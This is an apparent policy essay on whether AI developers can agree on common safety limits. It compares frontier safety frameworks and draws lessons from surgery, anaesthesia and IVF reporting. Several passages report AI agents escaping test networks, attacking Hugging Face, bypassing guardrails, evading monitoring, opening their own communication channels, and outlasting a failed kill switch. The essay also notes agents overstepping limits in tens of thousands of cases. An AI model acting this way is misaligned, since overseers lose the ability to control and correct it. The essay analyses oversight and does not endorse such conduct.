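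*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 individual heart surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009, as they learned to bypass blocked arteries without stopping the heart. KC and colleagues counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, which happened in about 3% of the 6,516 operations they analyzed. They adjusted for each patient's age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and general improvement over time.

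The table uses their main estimates to show how a patient's odds of dying change with each earlier operation of a given kind, and what that change would mean for a patient whose risk would otherwise be 3%.

| Earlier operation | Change in odds of death | Risk, starting from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's own failure | 19% higher | 3.5% |
| The surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower | 3.0% |
| A failure by a colleague at the same hospital | 3.5% lower | 2.9% |
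| A success by a colleague at the same hospital | No clear change | 3.0% |

Surgeons did worse after their own failures but better after their colleagues'. KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, a set of psychological ideas about how people account for events. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, such as a very sick patient, and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon who blames bad luck sees nothing to correct, but one who thinks a colleague made a mistake will try to avoid it. Surgeons learned more from their own failures when they had more past successes or had seen more of their colleagues fail.

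The distortion that Bennett and Snyder describe would make a surgeon's own failures look helpful, so it probably doesn't explain why KC and colleagues found the opposite. The estimate for failures by a surgeon's colleagues is less certain, because it was significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. The study also couldn't show which deaths among their colleagues' patients the surgeons knew about.

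Francesca Gino co-authored the surgeon study. The three researchers who write the blog Data Colada presented evidence of data tampering in four other papers she co-authored, all now retracted, and she sued them.

KC and colleagues also checked whether failures at other hospitals affected a surgeon's results, and found no significant effect. This is their most relevant result for competing companies, because two AI developers are more like two hospitals than two surgeons who work together. It gives a reason to doubt that news of a rival's accident will change much by itself. However, the surgeons might never have heard about deaths at other hospitals, whereas every developer heard about the attack on Hugging Face. The effect among colleagues suggests that lessons spread where people can see in detail what went wrong. Engineers who move between developers, or outside evaluators who work with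 several of them, might pass on that kind of detail.

### What developers changed after the agent incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not all respond to their agents' escapes in the same way.

| Developer | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models | Resumed by October, with tighter security and no internet access |
| OpenAI | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September |
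| Anthropic | Halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside companies | Summer |
| Anthropic, then OpenAI | Pledged to give embedded outside evaluators lasting access | September |
| Anthropic | Delayed training a new model by at least six weeks | November |
| Meta | Delayed its Muse model by several months | Announced in September |
| Google | Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, endorsed a slowdown | September |
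| All four | Signed the White House Accord | 29 September |

OpenAI's training pause is the clearest example of a developer stopping, adding safeguards and starting again. CNA reports that in October the company said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access. OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's delay began only after OpenAI had resumed, so the two companies did not pause together.

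OpenAI also made its own decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and explained that the company had to balance persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour, according to Fladgate. A competitor could accept this reasoning and still set a different bar. Meta's delay may not belong with the others, since a delay of several months announced in September may have started before the July attack.

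These were mostly simultaneous reactions. Each developer was responding to its own accidents, paused different activities and resumed them on its own timetable. The pledge on evaluators looks more like an emerging shared practice, because Anthropic made it first and OpenAI then promised to match it. But in the same month Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI's testing. Until the developers say what access evaluators will have, and to which models, two companies could keep the same pledge in very different ways.

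The developers came closest to a joint commitment in the White House Accord, which the heads of xAI and Nvidia also signed. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outsider should check it again. A committee of independent board members should oversee all three layers and make sure problems get fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

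The accord asks companies to make sure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Every signatory can support this aim, but it does not specify what an engineer should do. The anaesthetists' standards instructed the anaesthetist to stay in the room and specified what to check, instead of simply stating that patients must not run out of oxygen.

### Whether the incidents meet the four conditions

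Developers have good reason to feel exposed, since each of the four had its own incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it difficult to treat the problem as somebody else's because, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites, they were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had overstepped limits that independent evaluators considered acceptable.

Developers agree less about the cause. Some of the escapes happened because test networks were badly connected, which a developer could fix by checking the connections. But agents also bypassed guardrails, evaded monitoring and set up their own communication channels. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Developers who attribute the escapes to the network will repair it, while those who think the model is at fault will want to change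 how they train models or, like Amodei, slow down.

The most promising simple rule is to bar internet access during training, as OpenAI did when it resumed training. Other developers could copy this rule, and an outside evaluator could check it. The drawback is that agents that will work on the web need practice on something like the web. Trajectory Labs found that a local copy of a website helps only if agents can't get from it to the internet. A common rule would probably need to allow some exceptions, as the anaesthetists' standards did, and say who may approve them.

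At the moment, a developer that ignored such a rule would face few consequences. The accord creates no legal requirement, and Trump called it morally binding. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, but a court would have no agreed professional standard to compare its conduct with. If developers published one, a claimant could ask why the defendant had not followed it, and an insurer could charge more to companies that didn't. This is roughly what happened in anaesthesia. The risk of liability also gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer words like "guidance" to words like "standard".

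AI companies could also test each other's models before release, as Musk proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since been negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models, with a guarantee that neither would keep the other's data. As proposed, the agreement would cover only models already on the market, so it would have excluded the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

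### Companion chatbots and minors

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose companion chatbots play friends, partners or fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died that April sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, its general-purpose assistant. Both families claimed that the chatbots had contributed to their sons' deaths.

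The companies changed their products within months but chose different limits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and continued to serve teenagers. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s that November. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Anthropic already required users of its Claude app to be adults, a stricter limit that was not a response to these deaths.

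Ignoring the problem was riskier for companies here than in the agent incidents, because bereaved parents were suing them. The companies also had an obvious rule available, keeping minors out, though it only works if they can tell how old a user is. They agreed less on the cause of the harm. Closing companion characters to teenagers makes sense if the danger comes from a chatbot posing as a friend. But if it comes from how any chatbot responds to a user who talks about suicide, a general assistant needs better safeguards whether or not it plays a character. Character.AI and OpenAI responded differently partly because they sell different products.

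The law accounts for some of the similarity. In October 2025, California passed a statute that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Character.AI and Meta went further than the statute requires by excluding minors from companion chat.

Character.AI and Meta barred teenagers from chatting with AI characters about two months apart. One may have imitated the other, or both may have been responding to similar lawsuits and criticism. Meta called its measure temporary. If it readmits teenagers, the test of a norm will be whether Character.AI objects and keeps its ban or lifts it to win back young users.

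## Writing a limit that different developers can apply

The White House Accord's aim of keeping models from hacking is too vague to guide an engineer who has to approve or stop a release. For two developers to make the same decision about the same model, a limit has to specify the dangerous capability, the test for it, the result that triggers action, the safeguard required, who decides, and when developers will review the limit.

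### A draft limit on cyber capability

Suppose developers share a norm that nobody should sell the public a model that can break into well-defended computer networks by itself. The table turns this norm into a draft limit with invented numbers. For each part of the draft, the last column shows how two developers, A and B, could reach opposite decisions about the same model if the draft left that part out.

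| Part | Draft wording | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into a well-defended company network with no human help after the first instruction | A tests whether the model can break into networks, and it can. B tests whether it can write new viruses, and it can't. |
| Test | An outside evaluator runs the model ten times on each of 20 secret practice networks, with its safeguards switched off | A runs the model ten times on each network, and B runs it once. |
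| Trigger | The model gets into at least five of the 20 networks | Both see it get into 13. A is alarmed, but B points out that a human expert gets into 18. |
| Safeguard | Only vetted organisations may use the ability, and the public version must block 99% of outside testers' attempts to obtain it | A withholds the ability from the public. B sells it to everyone and watches for misuse. |
| Who decides | The evaluator decides whether the model has met the trigger, and the developer can't overrule it | A fault spoils part of the test. A's head of safety orders a new one, and B's head of sales goes ahead. |
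| Review | Every six months, and within 30 days of a serious adverse event | Two years later, A still tests on the old networks and the model gets in. B has switched to better-defended ones and it fails. |

The number of attempts can determine whether a model reaches the limit. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of getting into any of the 20 networks on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. If B runs it once on each network, it will get into two on average and has only about a 4% chance of reaching five. If A runs it ten times on each, its chance of getting into any one network at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, so it will get into 13 on average and is almost certain to reach five. If the limit specified 20 networks and a trigger of five but not the number of attempts, A would almost certainly withhold the model and B would probably release it. Ten attempts per network is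 closer to what a real attacker would make.

Even with the full draft, developers could disagree about which organisations count as vetted or how good a network's defences must be. They could attach examples to the limit, or let the evaluator settle such questions for everybody.

### Where the frameworks draw their lines

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, as well as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. METR found that the policies share several elements, including capability thresholds. But the companies don't all set those thresholds at the same level.

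METR's comparison also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

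The next table compares the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Capability | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers novel weapons. | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. | Critical: may bring a heightened risk of severe harm from such weapons unless Google adds safeguards. |
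| Cyber | None | High: removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. Critical: can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. | Critical: may bring the same heightened risk through cyberattacks. |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress. | High: has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. | Critical: may bring the same heightened risk through machine-learning research. |

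Google DeepMind and OpenAI use "critical" differently. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model may be too dangerous without additional safeguards. At OpenAI, additional safeguards start at High, which is below Critical. The two companies could therefore agree on how dangerous a model is, but Google DeepMind would call it critical and OpenAI would call it High. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it introduced another category, the tracked capability level, in certain domains. A competitor trying to copy Google DeepMind's practice would have to look at these earlier safeguards and tracked levels as well as the critical levels.

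Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds both concern people with only basic training. Anthropic's covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, while OpenAI's covers known biological or chemical threats. A model that helped a novice make a known poison that could kill a few people might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

OpenAI also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Without a fixed date, each developer could compare its new model with those its rivals already sold. Each model might then add only a little and never cross the threshold, even though together the models had made weapons much easier to build. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses a fixed date, but it gives the best AI models of 2023 as its example, so developers would need to agree on a date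 to share a limit.

The thresholds differ most for AI research. A model that works as a good assistant could cross OpenAI's threshold years before any model crosses Anthropic's, which requires a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the staff's cost.

Developers could easily misread Anthropic's alternative trigger, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic counts the pace as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years used to. If models' effective scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, normally grows ninefold a year, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. A developer that took "double" to mean twice nine would act at 18-fold growth.

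In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold is crossed only if progress is faster than before, even if AI is already doing much of the work. This matters if, for example, effective scale grows ninefold a year, as it did before, but would have grown only threefold without AI tools. AI has then doubled the pace by Anthropic's definition, because two threefold increases make a ninefold one, but the threshold is not crossed because the overall trend hasn't sped up. A rival that compared progress with and without AI would conclude from the same figures that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

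The companies also make these decisions differently. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report on the company's risks every three to six months. If their case rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve the report. OpenAI holds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release to customers. An internal advisory group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In both cases, the company makes the final decision about its own model, which the draft limit is meant to avoid.

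### Biological safeguards since May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not shown that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for similar help.

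The safeguards were more alike than the thresholds. Anthropic's protections include classifiers, which filter dangerous requests and answers, and exemptions for trusted users who need such information for their work. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways round the filters, and guards the model's weights against theft. OpenAI requires security controls for models rated High in biology, and safeguards against misuse if those models are released outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum lists further methods that are common among its members, with the known weaknesses of each. These include removing dangerous material from the training data and making a trained model forget it.

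How strong these protections must be is less settled. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard. The standard had covered threats from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing shows a weakness in limits that developers write for themselves, since a rival that had promised in April to match ASL-3 would have promised something stricter than Anthropic went on to apply.

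### Tiered access to cyber capabilities in 2026

In 2026 three developers restricted models or abilities that could be useful to hackers.

| Date | Model | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as High in cyber capability, as a precaution |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave large technology companies early access so that they could fix flaws in software |
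| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI rated it Critical, reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Google announced it with restricted initial access |

OpenAI's decisions are the easiest to trace to a written rule. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, having rated earlier models only High. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began the release two days later. But the framework had given clearer guidance on assigning that rating than on responding to it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that when OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025, it had not yet specified what safeguards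 a Critical model would need.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold in its policy when it restricted Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start. OpenAI expanded a similar programme for vetted users, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 14 April. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that Britain's business secretary, Liz Kendall, mentioned both programmes in a letter the next day and expected other companies to follow.

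The restrictions also differed in scope. OpenAI withheld one ability and let the public use the rest of Astra, whereas Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview, so the public could not use it even for help with a novel. Google's restricted initial release of Argon is weaker evidence of convergence on cyber access, because developers also limit new models for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

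Not all of these restrictions were voluntary, either. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Mythos 5.1's absence from Britain may therefore be due as much to the White House's request as to Anthropic's own policy.

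### Threshold, test, safeguard or process

Developers don't have to agree on all six parts of a limit at once. They could start with a shared threshold, test, or safeguard, or with only a shared way of making decisions.

A common threshold would do the most to lead developers to the same decisions, but it is probably the hardest to agree on. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" are open to interpretation, and Anthropic has had trouble defining even its own threshold for AI research. A developer would also have to accept its competitors' view of how much risk is worth taking.

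Developers would give up less by agreeing on a common test, because each could keep its own threshold and outsiders could still compare the models. AISI has already made such comparisons. Kendall wrote that AISI had found Mythos to be "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. An outsider can learn more from that statement than from two companies' separate claims that their models are High or critical.

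But somebody has to run the test, and most testing still takes place inside the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. In October a British minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Argon, though he did not name all of them. Government testers in different countries also use different methods, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to this.

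Tests also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in a long conversation. For example, a user might get a harmful answer by gradually changing the context. Developers could treat the common test as a minimum and add newer tests of their own, provided they published the results of both.

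The biological case shows that developers can use similar safeguards without agreeing exactly when a model becomes dangerous. Outsiders can check some safeguards by trying to get past them. But a list of required controls may not suit the next model. Anthropic gave up such lists for future models because it found them too rigid. A limit could avoid this problem by specifying a result, such as blocking 99% of outside testers' attempts, and letting each developer choose how to achieve it.

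Agreeing on the decision process alone is the easiest option, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards similar processes. Anthropic now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. A common process would make decisions easier to examine, but two developers could follow every step and still disagree. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

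In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes working with developers on voluntary technical practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that dangers now emerge while developers are still building a model. If so, a limit that applies only at release would come too late for some of these dangers. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, took place during a test.

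A shared safeguard may be enough for dangers during training, without a threshold. OpenAI bars its models from the internet during training, isolates them in several layers of software, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Another developer could copy these measures without first working out whether its own model was High or Critical.

For public release, developers would probably do best to start with a common test and a minimum safeguard for any model that reaches an agreed score. Each developer could still restrict its own models at a lower score. In biology, the safeguards are already similar, so it would be more useful for an outside evaluator to measure how well each company's filters work.

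### Limits that freeze or sink

One objection to a common limit is that it may preserve bad practice. Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments that respond to AI too early risk entrenching ineffective policies, and a voluntary limit could do the same. Anthropic's policy has contained rules that looked strict but worked badly. It once required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because staff were testing frequently at the expense of quality. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model could copy itself and survive without help, because it decided that the ability was less dangerous at that level than it had thought. If all developers had agreed to the original rules, each change would have needed everyone's consent.

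Regular reviews reduce this problem, but they have to be frequent. AISI estimated in April that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, models would become eight times as capable, by AISI's measure, between annual reviews and about 2.8 times as capable between six-monthly ones.

The other objection is that developers will agree only on what the least careful of them accepts. Suppose three developers' filters stop 99.9%, 99% and 90% of dangerous requests, and each developer receives 1,000 such requests. Together the filters let through 1 + 10 + 100, or 111. If the developers agree on a minimum of 95%, the weakest filter improves and the total falls to 61, provided the other two stay as they are. But if the other two are relaxed to the minimum, the total rises to 150.

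This assumes that attackers don't choose between developers. If they sent all 3,000 requests to the one with the weakest filter, 300 would get through before the agreement and 150 after it, even if every developer did the bare minimum. A low common standard can therefore help when attackers look for the easiest target. Otherwise, it helps only if the careful developers don't weaken their filters, so the limit should let members be stricter and require them to publish how well their own filters perform.

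Developers could also agree never to lower the minimum. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, includes a rule that standards "never fall below a level already set" and would let individual states set stricter ones. Anthropic's policy contains a softer, voluntary version. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

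A rule against any loosening would make mistakes harder to correct. If it had applied to each requirement separately, Anthropic could not have changed from three months to six. A better rule would protect the level of safety and let developers replace a requirement if an outside evaluator agreed that the new one worked at least as well. Under the draft cyber limit, for example, developers could replace an outdated practice network at any review, as long as the new one tested the same ability.

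## Choosing what to publish when buyers compare competitors

A developer that keeps a deployment limit may want to publish its test results and safeguards, so that rivals can check that it is holding back and cautious customers can choose it for that reason. But customers also compare models' capability scores, which a limit often lowers. If customers see only those scores, publishing them rewards the developers with the weakest limits.

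American fertility clinics have faced this kind of pressure since the 1990s, and heart surgeons in two states came under similar pressure. Researchers have shown in both cases how the choice of which figure to publish changes behaviour.

### Fertility clinics and the success rate

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) clinics fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer one or more embryos to the womb. Transferring more embryos raises the chance of pregnancy, but also the chance of twins or triplets, who face higher risks of premature birth, disability and death. The table shows this trade-off, assuming each embryo has a 30% chance of developing, independently of the others.

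| Embryos transferred | Any pregnancy | One baby | Twins | Triplets or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 9% | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 44% | 19% | 3% |
| 4 | 76% | 41% | 26% | 8% |

A clinic that competes on its pregnancy rate does best by transferring four.

In October 1992 Congress passed the *Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act*, which required clinics to report their pregnancy success rates every year from 1994. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention released the first report on 18 December 1997. Patients seem to have used the reports. Bundorf, Chun and colleagues found in *Do Markets Respond to Quality Information?* that clinics with higher birth rates had larger market shares after the reports began than before. Clinics with many young, easily treated patients lost market share, which suggests that patients took some account of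 whom a clinic treated.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine issued voluntary limits on embryo numbers in 1998. The limits, revised in November 1999, ranged from two embryos for women under 35 with the best prospects to five for women over 40. Jain, Missmer and Hornstein (2004) used the CDC's data to see what happened next. The table gives some of their results, as reprinted in *Reproductive medicine guidelines called effective* (Robeznieks, 2004).

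| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35: live-birth rate | 30.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| Under 35: pregnancies with three or more fetuses | 13.7% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Over 40: live-birth rate | 7.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| Over 40: pregnancies with three or more fetuses | 2.8% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The fall continued. According to the CDC's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance* for 2016, triplets and larger groups fell from 8.9% of babies conceived through such treatment in 2000 to 1.1% in 2016, and twins fell from 44.2% to 30.4%.

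### Separating guidelines, technique and reporting

The timing suggests that the guidelines caused much of the early fall in triplets. Between 1998 and 1999, the number of embryos transferred fell by 11.1% and the share of pregnancies with three or more fetuses fell by 20.8%, the steepest drop in the period. That share did not fall steadily among women over 40, for whom the limits were loosest, though they seldom had triplets anyway. But the guidelines applied to the whole country at once, so the researchers had no unaffected American clinics for comparison. Hornstein claimed only that the decrease was "associated with" the guidelines.

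Better technique probably helped too, by letting clinics transfer fewer embryos without losing pregnancies. Live-birth rates rose in every age group between 1997 and 2001. But for women under 35, more than half of that rise came in 2001, after most of the fall in triplet pregnancies. Doctors can also remove some fetuses early in a pregnancy, which *Temporal trends in the frequency of twins and higher-order multiple births* lists as a possible reason for the drop in triplet births in the mid-2000s. This is less likely to explain the results of Jain and colleagues, who counted pregnancies.

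Reporting can't explain the early fall, because the first reports pushed clinics the other way. They gave both the success rate and the multiple-birth rate but highlighted only the success rate. In 2004 the CDC added the rate of successful single births and highlighted that. *Information presentation and consumer choice* (Wu, 2019) studied the effect of this change. An early version of the study, *Information Presentation and Consumer Choice* (2016), found that patients had previously responded to success rates and ignored multiple-birth rates. After the change they began to favour clinics with fewer multiple births, although the old reports had also included multiple-birth rates.

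The new measure removed most of the reward for transferring three or four embryos. In the worked example, transferring three embryos instead of two raises the single-birth rate only from 42% to 44%, and transferring four lowers it. But the rate is still higher with two embryos than with one, at 42% compared with 30%. This may partly explain why twin births declined slowly at first. Cost was another reason, since most American patients paid for a failed attempt themselves, and MDedge reported that many feared transferring a single embryo would reduce their chances. Between 2013 and 2016, single-embryo transfer roughly doubled among women under 35, and twin rates fell by about 23%.

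A measure that covered a patient's whole treatment would favour one embryo at a time. If a clinic froze the second embryo and transferred it only when the first failed, the chance of a single baby would be 30% + (70% × 30%), or 51%, assuming freezing did no harm.

Freezing, however, gave clinics a new way to improve their figures. The CDC left out treatment cycles in which a clinic froze all the embryos, because such cycles could not produce an immediate pregnancy. *Effect of Embryo Banking* (Kushnir, Barad and colleagues, 2016) found that this excluded 22.7% of fresh cycles in 2013. Clinics that froze more than the average reported live births from 41.8% of thawed cycles, compared with 33.4% at other clinics. When Kushnir and colleagues counted every cycle started, the same clinics did worse, at 32.8% against 38.8%. They didn't adjust this comparison for patients' ages, and they work at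 a fertility centre that competes with others, but neither fact changes their main point that a clinic can raise its success rate by keeping likely failures out of the count.

The clinics' professional body eventually added a warning to its website that its data "should not be used for comparing clinics", after patients had used such data that way for years.

### Surgeons and the sickest patients

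New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that a database doesn't record. Surgeons could therefore improve their rates by operating well or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

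In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tried to distinguish the two. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They tracked patients who had a bypass and everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one.

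In the two states with report cards, bypass patients became healthier relative to those elsewhere. The researchers measured illness by hospital spending in the year before the operation, which fell by about 4% to 5%. It did not fall among heart attack patients as a whole. Surgeons did more bypasses, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

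When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had a bypass, as earlier studies had done, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The programme looked like a success if researchers left out the patients whom surgeons had turned away. The full data did show one benefit of the programme, as sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals.

Later researchers have disputed the finding about selection. In *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients*, Chen and Meinecke (2012) studied the early 1990s, when Pennsylvania's surgeons had a reason to improve their figures but patients could not yet read them. Deaths fell by only 0.05 percentage points, which they took as evidence that surgeons had neither avoided sick patients nor improved. Their result covers one state during a short period, so surgeons could have become choosier once patients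 could read the figures. In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature and found modest improvements in some outcomes, but also signs that surgeons avoided high-risk cases. Dranove and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the long-run effects might be positive.

### What AI developers publish

Developers publish four main kinds of document that rivals and buyers can compare. A system card describes one model's abilities, test results and safeguards. A risk report explains why the developer thinks the risks from its models are acceptable. Benchmark tables give scores on standard tests, and incident disclosures describe what went wrong. The columns on buyers and omissions in the next table are partly guesswork, because it is hard to observe why companies choose an AI model.

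| Document | What a competitor learns | What a buyer rewards | What a developer gains by leaving things out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Which dangers the developer tested for, and which safeguards worked | A capable model with few alarming results | It can omit prototypes that misbehaved |
| Risk report | How much risk the developer accepts, and on what evidence | A reassuring conclusion | It can omit weak evidence and staff who disagreed |
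| Benchmark table | How far ahead or behind it is | The highest score | It can omit tests on which it trails |
| Incident disclosure | Which control failed, and how | Few incidents, quickly repaired | It can omit the cause and how long it took to notice |

If a developer's system cards cover only the models it releases, it can abandon a badly behaved prototype, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and publish a favorable card for the next model. A clinic could similarly leave a poor cycle out of the success rate in its fertility report. A system card that listed every version tested would close this gap.

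A developer is most likely to lose customers over a limit when buyers compare benchmark scores. If it tests its model's hacking ability with the safeguards on, the model will look weaker than a rival's unrestricted one. Testing with the safeguards off produces a score that reflects an ability most buyers can't use. The developer could publish both scores, along with how well the restricted model does on ordinary security work, such as repairing faulty code. Buyers who want a useful model could then see that they lose little from the limit. However, rivals can also see from the scores how close the race is, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can make developers less careful.

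Another danger, suggested by the surgeons' response, is that a developer judged by the share of dangerous requests it blocks could block anything that mentions a virus, including a doctor's question about vaccines. To prevent this, the developer would also have to publish how often it refuses legitimate requests.

Incident rates can mislead in a similar way, even if developers state how many tests they ran. Suppose agents escape in one of every 1,000 easy tests and ten of every 1,000 hard ones. A developer that runs 8,000 easy tests and 2,000 hard ones can expect 28 escapes, or 2.8 per 1,000 tests. If it replaces half of the hard tests with easy ones, it can expect 19 escapes, or 1.9 per 1,000. Its agents are no safer, and it is less likely to find their faults. Developers would need to report hard and easy tests separately, using a common definition of each.

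California's law does little to prevent such omissions. It requires transparency reports as well as frameworks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify them, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter rules, but Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that the law yields "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance.

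### Why developers hold back

Some omissions are defensible, and some result from the law. The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements under California's law may now bring civil liability. This discourages lies, but it also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to promise little and to word those promises vaguely. The law lets developers redact trade secrets, though ZwillGen advises against redacting too much.

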